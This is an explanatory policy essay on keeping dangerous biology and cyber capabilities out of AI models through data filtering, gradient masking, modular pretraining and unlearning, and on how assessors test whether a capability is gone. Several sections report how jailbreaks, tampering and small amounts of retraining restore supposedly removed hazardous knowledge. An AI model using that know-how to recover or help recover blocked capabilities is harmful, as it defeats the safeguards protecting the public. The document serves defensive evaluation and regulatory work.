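When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens harmed models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. This difference grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

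The factor of 7,000 comes from predicting medical text, and a model will naturally be bad at predicting words it has never seen. The tests with questions are easier to interpret. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Another AI model rated the token-filtered models' answers to ordinary health questions as about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one of those answers described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

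Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model could learn to refuse questions about a subject it had not learned. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So a developer can combine token filtering with refusals, which is useful when both are required.

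Labelling errors are the main threat to filtering. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious, and a large enough model will still learn most of what it needs from the remaining text. But the stricter filters reduced performance on everything.

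It is also unclear how far the trend with size continues. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few in a prompt. Their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, so a regulator shouldn't accept the factor of 7,000 as an estimate for frontier models.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

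Developers can also deal with imperfect labels by training the model on the dangerous text but directing what it learns from that text into a designated part of the network. They delete that part after training. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking.

In ordinary training, the algorithm that adjusts the weights first calculates the gradient, which says how a small change in each weight would change the error. It then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form,

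θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for the weights, L is the error (the loss), ∇L is its gradient and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Selective gradient masking divides the weights into two groups before training begins. A small group, θ_F, will hold the knowledge to forget, and the rest, θ_R, will hold the knowledge to retain. The text comes in three kinds as well, because the classifier will be unsure about some of it. What happens next depends on the label:

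| Text | How the model makes its prediction | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | With both groups | Only θ_F, because the algorithm sets the gradient for θ_R to zero |
| Labelled harmless | With θ_F set to zero | Only θ_R |
| Unlabelled | With both groups | Both |

When training ends, the developer permanently sets θ_F to zero. The procedure in the first row keeps labelled dangerous knowledge out of the part of the model that remains. The procedure in the second row trains that part to work without θ_F, so that the deletion does little harm to the rest of what the model has learned.

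Dangerous text that the classifier missed (the third row) can change every weight, but in practice most of what the model learns from it still ends up in θ_F. Once those weights have specialised in a subject, new text on the subject changes them more strongly, whether or not it is labelled. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Under document filtering, the model would have learned normally from all 144 million tokens. Larger models retained less of the unlabelled knowledge after deletion, although the largest in this comparison was still tiny.

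A second test targeted biology, a more realistic subject, and included the labelling errors that come with it. The model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. (Attention heads move information between tokens, and hidden units process each token separately.) For any given level of general knowledge, masking removed more biology knowledge than either a filter for biology articles or a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking made training about 5% less efficient.

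The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it caught up with a model that had never lost its knowledge of the subject. A model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million, and the less strictly filtered one needed 85 million. Masking therefore protected against retraining about as well as filtering did, and its advantage over filtering is that it tolerates bad labels.

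The benefit of filtering in these comparisons also depends heavily on the experiment. In Shilov and colleagues' test, relearning took about seven times as much training after document filtering as after unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the ratio was only 1.5 for document filtering but 13 for token removal. O'Brien and colleagues found a ratio of more than ten against different methods. I would be wary of any single multiplier, and a developer that cites one should have to run the relearning attack on its own model.

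### Several models from one training run

Deleting the removable part leaves a developer with two models, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add a set of small modules to each layer of the network, one per subject, alongside a large core that is always on. The layer's output is the sum

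h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is what comes into the layer, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

During training, virology text always updates the virology module and sometimes also updates the core, with a probability of one half in the main experiment. Updating the core makes the full model better at virology but the separation less complete, so a developer under a strict capability requirement would want to lower the probability and accept a full model that is weaker at virology.

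That experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One run produced five versions, a general one and one for each subject. They performed nearly as well as five models trained separately on filtered data, with a fifth as much training. The modules also worked in combination, so four of them allow 16 versions.

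A simpler method did about as well on the basic comparison. It trains a model on general text only and then adds a small adapter for each subject. The modules were better when several subjects had to be on together, and when half the training data had no labels. To compare removal in the second case, Roland and colleagues asked what fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well on the forbidden subjects. The answer was 85% for both filtering and adapters, and 60% for modules. Modules clearly won, but a model that has got 60% of the way through an ordinary education in virology would be an odd thing to certify as lacking it. (Part of that 60% is general command of language, which helps with any text.)

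Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison, with full labels, on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with model size, and the modules gave results close to those of filtering. This supports Rathi and Radford's finding on a different set of subjects. However, the attack was mild, using about half a million tokens of retraining compared with 300 million in Deep Ignorance. No one tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

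### Moving knowledge out of a model that already has it

These methods all require the developer to plan ahead. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to get a similar result with models that were already pretrained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

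The researchers added eight new experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activated more than ordinary text did. They then trained the model further under much the same rule as selective gradient masking. Hazardous text updated only the new experts, and the model processed ordinary text without them. Extra penalties trained the router to separate the two kinds of text. After training, they removed the new experts and used a light round of unlearning to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

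On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 80.8% with the new experts attached and 32.4% after they were removed and the clean-up was applied. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than three points. Much of the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy came from the clean-up. Removing the experts alone left accuracy at 62.9%, so a good deal of the biology knowledge had evidently remained in the rest of the model. A similar round of unlearning on the original model, with no new experts, lowered accuracy to 41.6%.

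The main claim is that the removal lasts. Jin and colleagues put each model through 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training, with life-science material taken out. Qwen3.5 treated with RMU went back up from 44.1% to 78.3%, while their own version rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. However, they got that figure by reattaching the hazardous experts during the training, so that the experts could soak up any relevant learning, and then cutting them out again. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. Jin and colleagues also trained the stripped model directly, which is closer to what a downloader would do:

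| WMDP-Bio accuracy | Original | Stripped and cleaned | Trained with experts attached, then stripped | Stripped model trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

The last column matters most for an open-weight model. It shows that training unrelated to biology restored roughly half or more of the lost accuracy. Hostile training on biology papers would presumably restore more. The technique looks more useful to a company that keeps the full model, does all the training itself and wants to offer the public a reduced version.

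The stripped and cleaned model also lost some ability in neighbouring subjects. On Intern-S2, it scored 68.2% on MMLU's biology and health questions, while a model that had only gone through the unlearning step scored 85.8%. On all other subjects, the two scored within a percentage point of each other.

### Withheld training in Claude

Companies can also skip later training that would improve a dangerous skill. This is weaker than filtering, because the model still learns from whatever the pretraining data contains on the subject. Anthropic has tried skipping such training for cybersecurity.

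Anthropic says that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means trying to lower them more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. But it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experiment reduced its cyber capabilities.

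There is more to go on for Opus 5, released in July 2026. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says that it intentionally avoided training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Opus 5 improved substantially at them anyway, which Anthropic puts down to its becoming more capable in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the results, with the safeguards switched off and with Mythos 5, a stronger model for cyber work, as the comparison:

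| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least some success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

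A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw to make the program do what an attacker wants. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 starting points in open-source software and has to find a flaw without hints, then exploit it as far as it can. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that an earlier model found and has to produce a working exploit, with some of the browser's usual defences missing. ExploitBench is similar but uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with several stages.

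Opus 5 was thus almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. The withheld training may explain the gap, but the two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic didn't train a second Opus 5 with cyber tasks included. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative. Anthropic withheld cyber training from both Opus models, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5, so withholding the training didn't stop the skill from growing.

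The gap in exploitation also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. These networks contain outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, so an attacker probably has less need to write original exploits. The networks had no human defenders, and the institute concluded only that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly protected networks once it was inside.

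Anthropic deliberately avoided teaching Opus 5 to find serious vulnerabilities, but the model can still find them, so it would have failed a requirement that it lack this ability. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that block exploit writing but let users look for flaws in source code.

### Specific knowledge and general skill

The biology experiments and the Claude results differ because the biology capability depends on specific facts, while finding software flaws depends mostly on general programming skill. A model can't work out which mutations researchers observed in a particular strain of bird flu. It has to read about them, and only a small share of the training documents will contain that information. If a developer removes those documents, the model has nowhere else to learn it. Finding a flaw in a program mostly takes close reading of code and an understanding of how it will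 handle unexpected input, which a model learns from ordinary programming.

O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and what they call propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text or go along with harmful requests. Filtering toxic text out of training data has given disappointing results, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than those trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this is because abuse requires no precise knowledge. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

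It is less clear whether a developer can keep a model from learning cyber skills. Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to guessing, so a developer can remove facts about hacking. But a model that fails these multiple-choice questions might still find a flaw in code it is given. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security, and whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless text that a filter has approved. The Opus 5 results suggest that dangerous cyber abilities can emerge this way, at least in models this capable.

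Making a biological weapon takes both specific knowledge and general skill. The published methods for altering a virus are specific knowledge, and filtering the training data has a fair chance of keeping them out of a model. Troubleshooting in the laboratory draws on general skill and reasoning, which a model could learn from harmless biology texts. As models improve at reasoning, more of the help a novice needs may come from these general abilities, so a filter that worked on one generation of models could be less effective on the next.

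Before requiring that a model lack a capability, a drafter should therefore ask whether the capability depends on specific knowledge or on a more general skill. If it depends on specific knowledge, the requirement is demanding, but a developer can make a serious attempt to meet it, provided the rule exists before pretraining and specifies how much retraining and outside information the model must be able to receive without gaining the capability. Nobody has shown how to remove a skill like finding vulnerabilities while keeping the model good at programming, so requiring the absence of that skill would in effect limit how good the model may be at programming.

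## Erasing a capability after training and testing whether it is gone

If a capability requirement arrives after pretraining, the developer has to train a new model or try to erase the capability from the existing one by unlearning. Unlearning costs far less but is hard to verify, and the early checks were too easy to pass.

### The WMDP questions

Much of the research on erasing dangerous knowledge uses the 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

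The questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) are a proxy because a public test of real weapons knowledge would reveal that knowledge to attackers. They cover facts that lead up to the dangerous knowledge, are closely related to it, or form one component of it. For example, a question may cover laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses, but none covers how to make smallpox.

Li and colleagues cautioned that a model with a high score may know the facts but still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. They were more confident that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but later tests cast doubt on this inference.

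### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also released an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a language model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU retrains the model with one objective for dangerous text and another for harmless text:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the tokens of dangerous text

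L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the tokens of harmless text

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

h_new is a token's activations in one chosen layer of the model being changed, and h_old is the same token's activations in an untouched copy. The direction u is random but fixed during training, c sets how far along it the target lies, and ‖…‖² is a squared distance. The first objective pushes the activations for all dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers with input they can't use. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. The number α sets the balance between the two.

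RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Results on two larger models were similar.

The argument for unlearning over refusal training is that it should still work when a model is jailbroken. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first version, unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", so even jailbreaking cannot extract it.

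The evidence that the capability was gone was thin. Li and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak on a 34-billion-parameter model, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The jailbreak extracted the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The researchers acknowledged that RMU, the unlearning method, changes only three layers and so may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

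### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning succeeds, the weights should contain no clue to the answer. They would look the same, apart from random variation, if the true year had been different. In the notation of information theory,

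I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that are no help in guessing one another, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest. A model that had really lost the remaining facts would have to guess. Instead, every method they tested left a model that recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. (Guessing accounts for part of this. If the original scores 64% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing still gets 39% of the original's accuracy.)

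The result held for facts the model learned in pretraining. Facts taught later, in a short extra round of training, seemed easier to remove, so a developer shouldn't demonstrate an unlearning method on facts it has just added.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that originally scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%. The most effective jailbreaks raised these scores to no more than 39%. When the testers could also alter the model itself, including by a small amount of retraining, seven of the eight versions scored between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but it could barely hold a conversation.

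The WMDP score therefore measured whether a model answers correctly when asked in the ordinary way. This is useful to know about a chatbot, but it can't show that a capability is absent. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, a 2026 paper, describes a method that lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting its activations while it ran, without changing any weights. Anyone with the weights can run the original model by leaving out the redirection.

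A score near 25% can suggest that a model is confused rather than ignorant. A model that knew no virology but was otherwise competent might score higher by using clues in how the options are written, such as by choosing the longest. That may be why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored higher than the ones treated with circuit breaking.

A method can also do the opposite and stop a model from answering without lowering its test score much. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) reduced the share of dangerous requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered from 17.9% to 1.5%, while the model still answered all the matching harmless requests. But its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, and Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. It would therefore count as blocking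 here, although the paper calls it unlearning.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish suppressing an answer, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting. They define true forgetting as producing a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. They reviewed literature up to mid-2026, and none of the families of methods they covered achieves this.

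### More durable unlearning

Newer methods withstand retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why older ones are weaker. Some patterns in a model's activations are common to nearly all text on a subject, while others vary from one passage to the next. Ordinary unlearning mostly disrupts the common patterns, but any further training on the subject tends to restore them, along with the knowledge that depends on them.

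Xiao and colleagues removed the common patterns from the calculation, so that unlearning had to act on the finer details. They combined this with two other techniques and used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on four-fifths of the facts and asking about the remaining fifth:

| Llama-3.1-8B | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: original model | 64.0% (no unlearning) | – | 65.1% |
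| Biology: RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| Biology: new combination | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| Cybersecurity: original model | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – | 65.1% |
| Cybersecurity: RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Cybersecurity: new combination | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

This is a big improvement. After retraining, the biology score stayed close to guessing, and the model lost little general knowledge. But Xiao and colleagues tested mainly retraining and left jailbreaks for later work. They also retrained on only part of a question set, far less than the 300 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models, so we can't tell from these two results whether the best unlearning now matches filtering.

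Other attempts have been less successful. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a standard unlearning method with a hardened version on Zephyr-7B. After retraining on just 60 examples, the standard version scored 63% on WMDP-Bio, about what Li and colleagues measured for the model before unlearning. The hardened version scored 36%, which is much lower but still clearly above guessing.

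Making a model resist relearning can also reduce its general ability. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several methods until Zephyr-7B did about equally badly on the WMDP questions. A method designed to resist relearning left the model with 41.4% on MMLU, while another left it with 53.5%. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such a large loss is avoidable, at least on small models.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

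An unlearned model can keep its MMLU score and still be useless to a virologist, because few of MMLU's 57 subjects involve virology. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that RMU preserved scores in college biology and computer science but greatly reduced them in introductory virology and computer security. Their harmless training text came from Wikipedia articles on a wide range of subjects, so nothing in it distinguished dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

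Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, measured this with 100 harmless questions in each field, written to be as close as possible to the WMDP questions. They also tried several jailbreaks on each model and recorded the most successful. These are some of the biology results:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Bio, best jailbreak | MMLU | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
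| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |

RMU lowered Zephyr's score by about one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the neighbouring questions. Llama scored nearly the same on WMDP after RMU as after another method, SimNPO, but a jailbreak brought back most of the knowledge after SimNPO and very little after RMU. The RMU version of Llama did no better than guessing on harmless biology.

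OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the neighbouring questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The original models' near-perfect scores suggest that the questions are easier than the expert level Diamant and colleagues intended. If so, the losses look worse, because the unlearned models were failing fairly easy questions.

Some of the knowledge that seemed lost was only hidden. After another method, ELM, Zephyr scored 28% on the neighbouring questions, but 93% when the prompt included related material. The related material also raised its score on the dangerous questions, from 27% to as much as 56%. After the other methods, scores recovered little or not at all when related material was added.

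Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for the damage inside the model. They used three sets of text: the material to forget, legitimate material from the same fields, and general articles. For each set, they calculated how sensitive the model's prediction errors were to each weight before and after unlearning. With the RMU method on Llama-3.1-8B, this measure changed by 7.1% for the material to forget, 6.0% for the related legitimate material and 0.2% for the general articles. The model's perplexity rose about a hundredfold on the related legitimate material but stayed the same on general text. Some of the 12 methods they tried had barely changed the model.

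Ronchetti tried to prevent this damage by blocking any weight changes that would affect how a model processes a sample of harmless questions from the same field. This protected the harmless answers but didn't produce selective forgetting. On IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, one version reduced accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 38.4% to 28.1%, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy from 52.4% to 32.3%. Whenever the WMDP score dropped substantially, general ability dropped too. This fits the evidence from filtering that cybersecurity skill is hard to separate from general skill, though Xiao and colleagues did separate the two on their question set.

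### A test procedure

An assessor can't try every way of getting an answer out of a model. Che and colleagues point out that prompting can only put a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because an untried prompt might draw out something worse. So the assessor should decide before testing starts how much effort to put into these attempts.

Specifying the test means writing down who will do it, how many hours they have, which prompts and software they may use, how many attempts the model gets and how many tokens it may use in each. The European Union's code of practice, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), calls for signatories to match the abilities of likely misusers. It lists tools, further training and the computing power available for each answer as examples of what testers may need to adjust.

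Test results can depend heavily on computing power. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software engineering tasks improved by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard limit. A small token limit may therefore be adequate for testing whether a model knows facts about viruses but would be a serious flaw in a test of hacking.

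The assessor also needs to show that the test can detect the capability. One way is to run it on a model known to have the capability, such as the developer's version from before unlearning. If that model fails too, the test is broken or too hard. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by researchers at the UK institute, warns that a low pass rate can be misleading because a software bug can make a task unsolvable. Reading a sample of the failed attempts should show whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or never had working tools.

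Next, the assessor should repeat the test with web search, ordinary software and relevant documents supplied, because the model may use information it can't recall, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. The assessor should report results with and without these aids separately, since a capability that appears only with the aids may need a different remedy, such as restricting them on a closed service.

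For an open-weight model, the assessor should then retrain it within a stated budget and test it again. Besides data, expertise and computing time, the budget should cover the number of retraining methods, since a defence that resists one method may fail against another. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which provides a common toolkit with nine attacks, published studies use such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests before release.

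Retraining tests are also useful for closed models. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of retraining usually produced a larger gain than the best jailbreak, so the retraining result gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar jailbreak might achieve. They compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. If a closed model fails after retraining, its developer has less reason to be confident that it will resist future jailbreaks, though it may not have failed in ordinary use.

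Testers should measure general ability at the same time, including knowledge close to the forbidden subject. Otherwise a model can pass because it no longer works properly, like the one in Che and colleagues' study that could barely hold a conversation. Experts should write the questions about this nearby knowledge and keep them secret, or a developer could preserve only the facts being tested and lose the rest.

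The assessor should repeat the tests when tools or methods improve. RMU withstood the jailbreak its inventors tried in 2024, but other methods defeated it within months, even though the model hadn't changed. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models gain more from large token limits than older ones, so a limit that was ample for one generation can be too low for the next.

### What 300 failures show

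Suppose an assessor gives a model 300 independent attempts at a forbidden task and it fails every time. If its true success rate on each attempt is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For n attempts without a success, this limit is about 3/n, so 30 attempts give about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

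A success rate below 1% may not be reassuring. If the true rate were just under 1%, a user who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. This matters less if the user can't recognise a success, as with a laboratory protocol that takes weeks to try out. It matters more in hacking, where a program can check each exploit automatically.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 tries at each of ten tasks, and a model that fails a task on the first try will always fail it, the assessor has only ten pieces of evidence. The limit then rises from 1% to 26%. Adding tasks is usually more informative than repeating the same ones.

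The 1% figure applies only to the same kinds of task, prompts and tools, with the same token limit and model weights. Failed attempts with 1 million tokens, however many, can't show what the success rate would be with 10 million tokens or after a day of retraining. Thorough testing also takes a lot of compute, since 300 attempts at 10 million tokens each could use 3 billion tokens for a single combination of prompt and tools. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK institute advises interpreting any estimate of a model's cyber risk in light of the computing budget used to produce it.

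### Stating the effort in the requirement

A finding that a capability is absent is always relative to a stated effort. An assessor can honestly report that nobody found the capability within that effort, and a requirement should ask for no more than that. The earlier example of a capability requirement left its "stated limits of effort" blank. A version that an assessor could apply might read:

> An independent assessor must give the model at least 300 attempts across at least 100 secret tasks. In each attempt, the model may use up to 10 million tokens, web search and the listed documents. It must not complete any task. Before an open-weight release, the model must also pass after being retrained with each method on the regulator's list, using up to 300 million tokens of specialist text. The assessor must publish the model's scores on neighbouring legitimate subjects and repeat the tests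 every six months.

The numbers are illustrative, and a drafter should choose the actual ones based on whom the rule is meant to stop. A rule written to stop an amateur shouldn't be cited as protection against a government laboratory.

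## Setting an outcome requirement and testing whether it is met

An outcome requirement makes most sense when a model's abilities don't reliably predict the harm that follows. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is true of nearly all misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that no one can meaningfully answer a question about a model's safety without specifying the context in which people will use it.

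Narayanan and Kapoor's simplest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and the reader should look at the attached file. Office workers send emails like that every day. The harmful part is the attachment, which the criminal never shows the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation raises a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately.

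They conclude that the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, belong where attackers use the model's output. They also favour monitoring accounts, because an analyst who can see hundreds of requests from one user has far more evidence than a model judging a single request. All of these defences count towards meeting an outcome requirement.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) thinks they still go too far, because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. The filtering experiments support Cullen on biology, since keeping specific facts out of a model is sometimes feasible and does little harm to its other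 abilities.

Part of the essay is also out of date. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information about pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were other steps, such as culturing cells without killing them. Models have since become good at troubleshooting laboratory work, so it is no longer safe to assume that a model adds little to what an attacker could find with a search engine.

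A regulator also can't wait to measure the harm a model does when that harm could be a pandemic. A regulator who acts early may impose useless rules, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. An outcome requirement for catastrophic harm therefore has to limit the amount of harm that is forecast before the model is released.

### Writing the limit

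A risk threshold has two common forms. Let H be the harm that occurs in a stated period and S a level of severity. The first form limits the total probability of harm at least that severe:

P(H ≥ S) ≤ p

The second limits how much the model adds:

P(H ≥ S, with the model) − P(H ≥ S, without the model) ≤ d

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of the second form: the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a stated number of percentage points. Suppose the stated damage is $10 billion, the yearly chance of it without the model is 4%, and the permitted increase, d, is half a percentage point. A developer may then release a model that raises the chance to 4.5%. If the regulator had instead set a total limit of 3%, no developer could comply, because the chance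 was already 4% without the model.

The example's wording refers to the likelihood of criminals "using an AI system" to cause the damage. That likelihood can rise while the total damage stays the same, because criminals who would have caused the damage anyway may switch to the AI system. The formula above avoids this problem by counting harm from any source, with and without the model.

A single cut-off also treats very different harms alike. With S at $10 billion a year, a year with $1 trillion of damage counts no more than one with $11 billion, and a year with $9 billion counts for nothing. A drafter can reduce this problem by setting several limits, with lower probabilities for worse harms. (Statutes that define catastrophic harm usually pick one cut-off.)

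The limit also needs a unit. A limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow a service that handles a billion conversations a day to cause one every day. A yearly limit for each model would let a developer release ten models that each use the full allowance. A yearly limit for the whole industry would avoid both problems, but a regulator would have to divide it among competing companies.

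Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk threshold, because setting it involves trading harms against benefits and deciding how much safety should cost and how to treat uncertainty. The UK's nuclear regulator calls a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Two thresholds like these would suit AI better than one, since few estimates of AI risk are precise enough to show which side of a single threshold a model is on.

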